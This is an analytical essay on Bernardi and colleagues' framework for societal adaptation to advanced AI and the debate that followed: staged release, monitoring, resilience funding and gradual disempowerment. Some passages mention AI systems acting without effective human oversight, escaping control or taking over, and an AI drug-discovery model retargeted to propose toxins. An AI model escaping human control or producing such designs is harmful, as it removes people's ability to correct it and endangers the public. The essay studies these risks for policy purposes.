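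The second step may require new inventions, just as car crashes led to the invention of the airbag. Researchers also have to weigh the benefits of each measure against its drawbacks, including any useful activity it would prevent. The 2024 examples don't include this comparison, and Bernardi and colleagues say a proper treatment would need far more detail.

Society may fail to act even when experts know what to do. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues identify three obstacles: different parts of society may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack the money or skill to respond, and countries may fail to coordinate. In 2024, for example, the UK AI Safety Institute had not received access to some frontier models before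 release, reportedly in part because it was difficult to coordinate with similar institutes elsewhere.

Adapting is harder because AI capabilities spread quickly. If other developers can match a new capability within months, a response that takes decades will arrive far too late. Some damage may also be hard to reverse. For example, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that mass unemployment could cause political instability, which would be much harder to fix than the early stages of automation.

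Their nine recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Understanding:** measure and predict AI risks, let outsiders scrutinise important decisions by AI companies, and set up incident reporting.
- **Implementation:** release frontier systems in stages, improve public understanding of AI, and punish known harmful uses.
- **Strategy:** use AI for defence, cooperate internationally, and invest in adaptation.

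These recommendations are sensible but broad. For example, "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" calls on governments, philanthropists and companies to invest "sufficient funds" without estimating the amount or setting priorities for spending it.

### Where adaptation ends and control begins

Staged release fits awkwardly on that list. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, defines it as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined period. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, but they classify it as a diffusion intervention. It can't count as adaptation under their definition, which holds the spread of capabilities fixed.

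The recommendation is still consistent, because a measure can help people adapt without being adaptation. Solaiman writes that the time between stages is meant for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious use. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said this allowed time to analyse risks and learn from the smaller models before releasing larger ones.

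It is possible to separate the two effects. Let H(D, A) be the expected harm when a capability spreads in pattern D and society has made preparations A. Staged release changes the pattern from D₀ to D₁, and people use the delay to improve their preparations from A₀ to A₁. The total reduction in harm is then:

[H(D₀, A₀) − H(D₁, A₀)] + [H(D₁, A₀) − H(D₁, A₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the delay if nobody prepares, and the second is the benefit of adaptation. If nobody uses the extra time to adapt, the second bracket is zero, and staged release may do little more than postpone the harm.

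Alignment research is harder to fit into the framework. Bernardi and colleagues suggest investing in making AI systems follow human wishes, even where people can't supervise them, as a "defence" against loss of control. But they classify training a model to give safer outputs as capability-modifying. The distinction between a system's tendencies and its abilities doesn't explain the difference, because alignment and training a model to refuse requests both change what it tends to do and leave its abilities alone.

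Even if alignment does count as adaptation, it seems wrong to class it as "defence". The initial harm in this example is that AI makes important decisions without effective human oversight. Making an unsupervised system trustworthy lessens the consequences of that harm without preventing it, which is how the framework defines remedy. Research that helps people supervise AI would be a defence, and the work Bernardi and colleagues cite is of this kind, but their wording covers much more.

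Defensive AI raises a similar problem. When a company builds a tool for finding software flaws and gives it to defenders first, it changes both which capabilities exist and who has them. The paper's abstract defines adaptation in relation to "a given AI capability", so the tool can count as adaptation if the attackers' capabilities are held fixed while the defenders' improve. The definition in the introduction holds all capabilities fixed, which would exclude the tool.

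The 2024 framework also classifies some interventions differently from Anderljung's earlier paper with Hazell. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers altered a drug-discovery program in 2021 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours. Since the researchers had used publicly available data and software, Anderljung and Hazell thought that having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders was probably more important. They called this screening a restriction on capabilities, because making a poison requires chemicals as well as a design. The 2024 framework would class it as avoidance, because it does not interfere with the AI itself.

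This matters little to someone using the framework to think of ideas, but more to anyone measuring how much society spends on adaptation, as the OECD does for climate. Counting alignment research would make that total look much larger without any increase in protection for places like hospitals.

The argument for adaptation begins with developers whom nobody can control, so a useful test is whether a measure still works when the developer refuses to cooperate. Backup generators and phishing training do, but a careless developer can skip staged release and alignment. At least five of the nine recommendations depend partly on the companies that build frontier models: risk measurement, outside scrutiny, staged release, defensive AI, and the joint testing proposed under international cooperation. Relying on them is reasonable while they are ahead, but these measures will do less about a dangerous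 model from another developer.

Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers would take the paper as a reason to weaken controls on developers. In a statement on its possible adverse impacts, they call capability-modifying interventions "crucially important" and warn that adaptation can't guarantee safety. They write that even successful adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky deployment decisions.

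Biology shows why the warning was needed. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Having better AI than the attacker is little help in that case. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare ways to restrict such capabilities before they spread.

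## Bernardi's later work and the debate over adaptation since 2024

After the 2024 paper, Bernardi started a newsletter, *Achieving AI Resilience*, to explain the idea to more people. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* he argues that societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, and his main example is the car. Road deaths rose with traffic for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though vehicle numbers kept growing. Bernardi credits crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, along with safety campaigns, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

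The example supports his claim that a society can reduce the harm from a technology without giving it up. Speed limits are an especially good parallel because they change how people drive without changing how fast the car can go. Seatbelts and airbags fit less well. They are parts of the car, and governments could require them because fairly few companies made cars. The closest equivalent in AI is regulating developers, and Bernardi's case for adaptation begins with the worry that there will be too many of them to regulate.

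The dates are not very encouraging either, since cars had been on the roads for more than 70 years by 1970. But Bernardi notes that complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, so the response came fairly quickly once people demanded one.

Bernardi adds that nobody can easily tell whether a capability such as finding software flaws helps attackers or defenders more. People who want to release models freely and those who want to restrict them can therefore both say they are reducing risk, and he calls the dispute largely "a battle of ideology rather than empirics". He would look instead at who is using a system and what they could damage with it, which requires information that governments mostly don't have.

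### Monitoring AI after release

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should themselves collect three kinds of data: which industries build AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Tests before release can't fully predict what happens once people combine a model with other tools and use it at work.

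Their main proposal is to link the three. Usage data might show, for example, that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems. A bias in one system could then shut the same applicants out of jobs across an industry, which no single employer's records would reveal.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start cheaply, by asking officials who already catalogue AI risks to look for public reports of harm. Governments could later require companies to report major incidents, or appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints from citizens. They could also ask companies how heavily each industry uses a model, how many minutes a month it is unavailable, and how often AI applications use tools such as a web browser. Britain has precedents for this. Its Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys.

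The paper acknowledges several difficulties. People type private information into chatbots, companies want to keep their markets secret, and details of misuse can help other criminals. The paper also reports that accident investigators have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that monitoring does little without institutions that can act on the results.

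Open-weight models are a more basic problem. A cloud company that hosts one can still see how customers use it, but people who run it on their own hardware don't have to report to anyone. Monitoring therefore works best on the companies that are easiest to regulate anyway. For the users who made adaptation necessary, governments would need evidence of the harm itself, such as police records, hospital data and surveys of victims. Stein and colleagues include incident tracking and surveys in their plan, and for the risks in the 2024 paper, these probably matter more than anything a developer can supply.

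### AI companions

Bernardi later wrote about AI companions in *Friends for sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute. These are digital characters designed to offer emotional support and ask users about their lives. Bernardi argues that they are quickly becoming mainstream, citing more than 150 million users for Snapchat's My AI, an estimated 25 million for Replika and 660 million for Xiaoice. He asks how they will affect individuals and society in the long term.

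AI companions are hard to fit into the 2024 framework because there is no attacker, the users want the product, and it is unclear which event would count as the initial harm. *AI Companionship*, a blog post by Mercury that cites Bernardi's essay, mentions a survey of 1,006 Replika users in which 90% reported feeling lonely, more than four times the national average. A single survey can't show whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek them out. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and link their use of the product to what happens to them, which is the kind of connection Stein and colleagues want governments to make.

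### Who has used the adaptation paper

Bernardi's clearest direct influence is on a method for measuring how well a country could cope with AI risks. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) repeat his argument that controls on models will weaken as training gets cheaper, and use some of his adaptive measures. Bernardi and colleagues trace how a particular harm happens, while Gandhi's group looks for indicators of a whole society's condition. These cover vulnerability (such as reliance on digital services), the capacity to cope with an emergency (such as stocks of medicine), and the capacity to adapt over the longer term (such as screening orders for synthetic DNA).

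Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, chemical and biological screening, and government cybersecurity. They did not give the country a score. They couldn't say whether Australia was doing well enough, because nobody has defined an adequate level of resilience and they had no results from other countries for comparison. A method like this might eventually help a government decide how much to spend on adaptation, but it isn't ready for that yet.

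Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the method to companies and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A company can help society cope by giving customers tools to spot failures, while also making society more vulnerable because so many people come to depend on its product. Simons and colleagues cite Bernardi for the shift towards preparing for harms that are likely to happen anyway, but they worry that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use the term when promoting their charitable work and opposing regulation, and using it can shift responsibility to the people who live with the results.

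Others share parts of this concern. The campaign group Connected by Data pointed out in *AI and Resilience* (2024), published a month before Bernardi's paper, that a system can also be resilient in a bad way, by reproducing its old habits and biases when circumstances change. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* presents the views of 386 experts, most of whom thought individual grit would not be enough. Bernardi and colleagues warned that adaptation should not excuse reckless developers, but their definition of resilience leaves open who is responsible for which parts of it. Bernardi listed that question among the subjects for future newsletters.

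Some citations are weaker evidence of support for Bernardi's argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites him for the uncontroversial point that resilience needs many disciplines and institutions at once. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) takes a figure for Snapchat's companion from the Ada Lovelace Institute but does not use Bernardi's argument. BlueDot Impact has made audio versions of the 2024 paper and the newsletter post for its students, but because Bernardi co-founded BlueDot, this is a sign of reach rather than independent approval.

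### What the International AI Safety Report found

The most prominent treatment of the subject is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They cite Gandhi's framework, so some of Bernardi's thinking may have reached them indirectly, but their scheme comes mostly from research on disasters and infrastructure. It divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to prevent the next one. They use "adaptation" only for the last of these, whereas Bernardi uses it for nearly the whole scheme.

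Bengio and colleagues also point out that one sector's recovery can depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Bernardi's framework follows one chain of harm at a time, so someone using it could easily miss this kind of dependency.

They say there is little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against AI risks, and most of their examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Bernardi's framework is therefore still mainly a way to generate options, and nobody has shown which ones are worth the money. Backup systems and vaccine stockpiles may still be good ideas despite the lack of evidence.

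Funders have started to pay for some adaptation work. The UK AI Security Institute offered seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for protecting societal systems. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a range of causes, including AI resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues give a standard economic explanation for the gap, which is that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has much reason to pay for it. These programmes are consistent with the recommendations in Bernardi's paper, though it may not have inspired them.

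### Slow adoption and fast access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After the first power stations opened, factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive, because their owners had to rebuild them around electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

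Narayanan and Kapoor cite Bernardi's paper twice, once on regulation that slows the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous, and once on measures that would help however AI develops. But they use "diffusion" to mean people changing how they work, which is slow, whereas Bernardi uses it to mean people getting access to a capability, which can be very fast. Both can be right, and the combination is worrying because a criminal can use an open-weight model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to replace its software. Slow adoption protects society from hasty uses of AI, but it also delays the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would give defenders incentives to adopt AI sooner.

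Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Bernardi about restricting AI. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restrictions on dangerous capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. They think such limits are unenforceable and create single points of failure. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, one leak can undo it, and if everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes everyone. They cautiously recommend open models as a source of resilience, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Bernardi thinks successful adaptation might make openness an acceptable risk.

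The AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes a position closer to Bernardi's. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between the best models acquiring a capability and everyone else getting it. Her argument starts from the same falling costs as Bernardi's, but she does not mention his paper by name, so it looks like a parallel argument. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land.

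Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded from this that the buffer for that capability had already begun. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers have since released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out such help. A government that accepts Toner's argument should therefore already be stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders.

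### Whether institutions can keep up

The buffer is useful only if it is long enough. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, which leaves little time to pass laws.

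METR's estimate counts against the assumption that institutions will have time to complete Bernardi's cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and implementing them. It doesn't show how long the buffer is, because that depends on how far other developers lag behind the leaders, which Epoch AI put at about four months for open-weight models in early 2026. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and succeeding at half of them doesn't show that a model can reliably run a business or an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, since people would still be slow to adopt them. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but attackers have no regulators to satisfy and can tolerate many failures.

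Toner concedes that adaptation may not be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. The best reply is to rely on defenses that don't have to be redesigned for every model. Stocks of protective equipment, offline backups and drugs that work against many viruses will be useful whichever AI system an attacker uses, and governments can buy them before they know the details of the threat. Practice may help too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as preparation for the next generation of threats, but concedes that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents. A government that is still dealing with the last model when the next one arrives will not learn much from the experience.

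### Attackers and defenders

Adaptation may also fail if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that automated tools for finding software flaws favour defenders, who can look for flaws before releasing a program. Bengio and colleagues are less sure. They describe Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025, but warn that similar tools can help attackers. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

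Recent cyberattacks offer some support for Bernardi's position. On 24 November 2026, the news site CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

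This supports two of Bernardi's premises, that dangerous capabilities get past controls on developers and that ordinary defences can still work when they do. It can't show that organisations will follow good practice, and the rise in attacks is a problem only because many don't. It also doesn't cover attacks that the agency missed, or better models. If good practice stops 98 attacks in 100, ten times as many attempts will still produce ten times as many break-ins unless defenders also improve. Success in cybersecurity is also weak evidence about pandemics, because biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone within days.

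### Harm that nobody can undo

Remedies such as insurance can repay a stolen deposit but cannot bring back people who die in a pandemic. Against harm like that, Bernardi's framework has to rely on avoidance and defence, and on restricting the capability for as long as restrictions last. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for buffers because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

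An announcement on 5 December 2026 shows how restriction and adaptation can work together. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies also said they would switch to newer American standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. In Bernardi's terms, withholding the methods slows diffusion, and switching standards is a defence.

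The case supports the premise that the leading developers will often discover a dangerous capability first and can give everyone else some warning. Those warned were fortunate to have new standards to move to, which cryptographers had spent years preparing against a different threat, quantum computers. This is a good argument for defences that don't depend on predicting exactly what AI will do.

But nobody knows when another developer will find the same weaknesses or whether that developer will keep quiet, so it is unclear how much warning the announcement gives. Getting every bank and hospital to change its systems is also much harder than getting two AI companies to change their own. If the weaknesses affect encryption, new standards will not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

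### Institutions that no longer need people

All of these replies assume that institutions will want to protect people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will last. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers and taxpayers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers do most of the spending. If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. The companies that gain this business can then use their money to influence the rules.

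This problem is harder than the one in Bernardi's example of AI decision-makers, where a government agency removes a harmful system. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the agency may no longer be able or willing to do so. Society could become less able to adapt even while the economy grows and everything looks fine.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people and organisations will stay in control, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. That prediction relies on the slow adoption they expect. A better reply is that protecting institutions can be a form of adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor put democracy, the free press and fair labour markets among the first things to strengthen, and Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence people are losing. The data on AI use by industry that Stein and colleagues proposed would be a start, although it would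 show where companies use AI more clearly than it would show who makes the decisions.

Measuring the problem won't give anyone a reason to fix it, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. But their argument is a reason for governments to start early, while they still depend on people's work and taxes.
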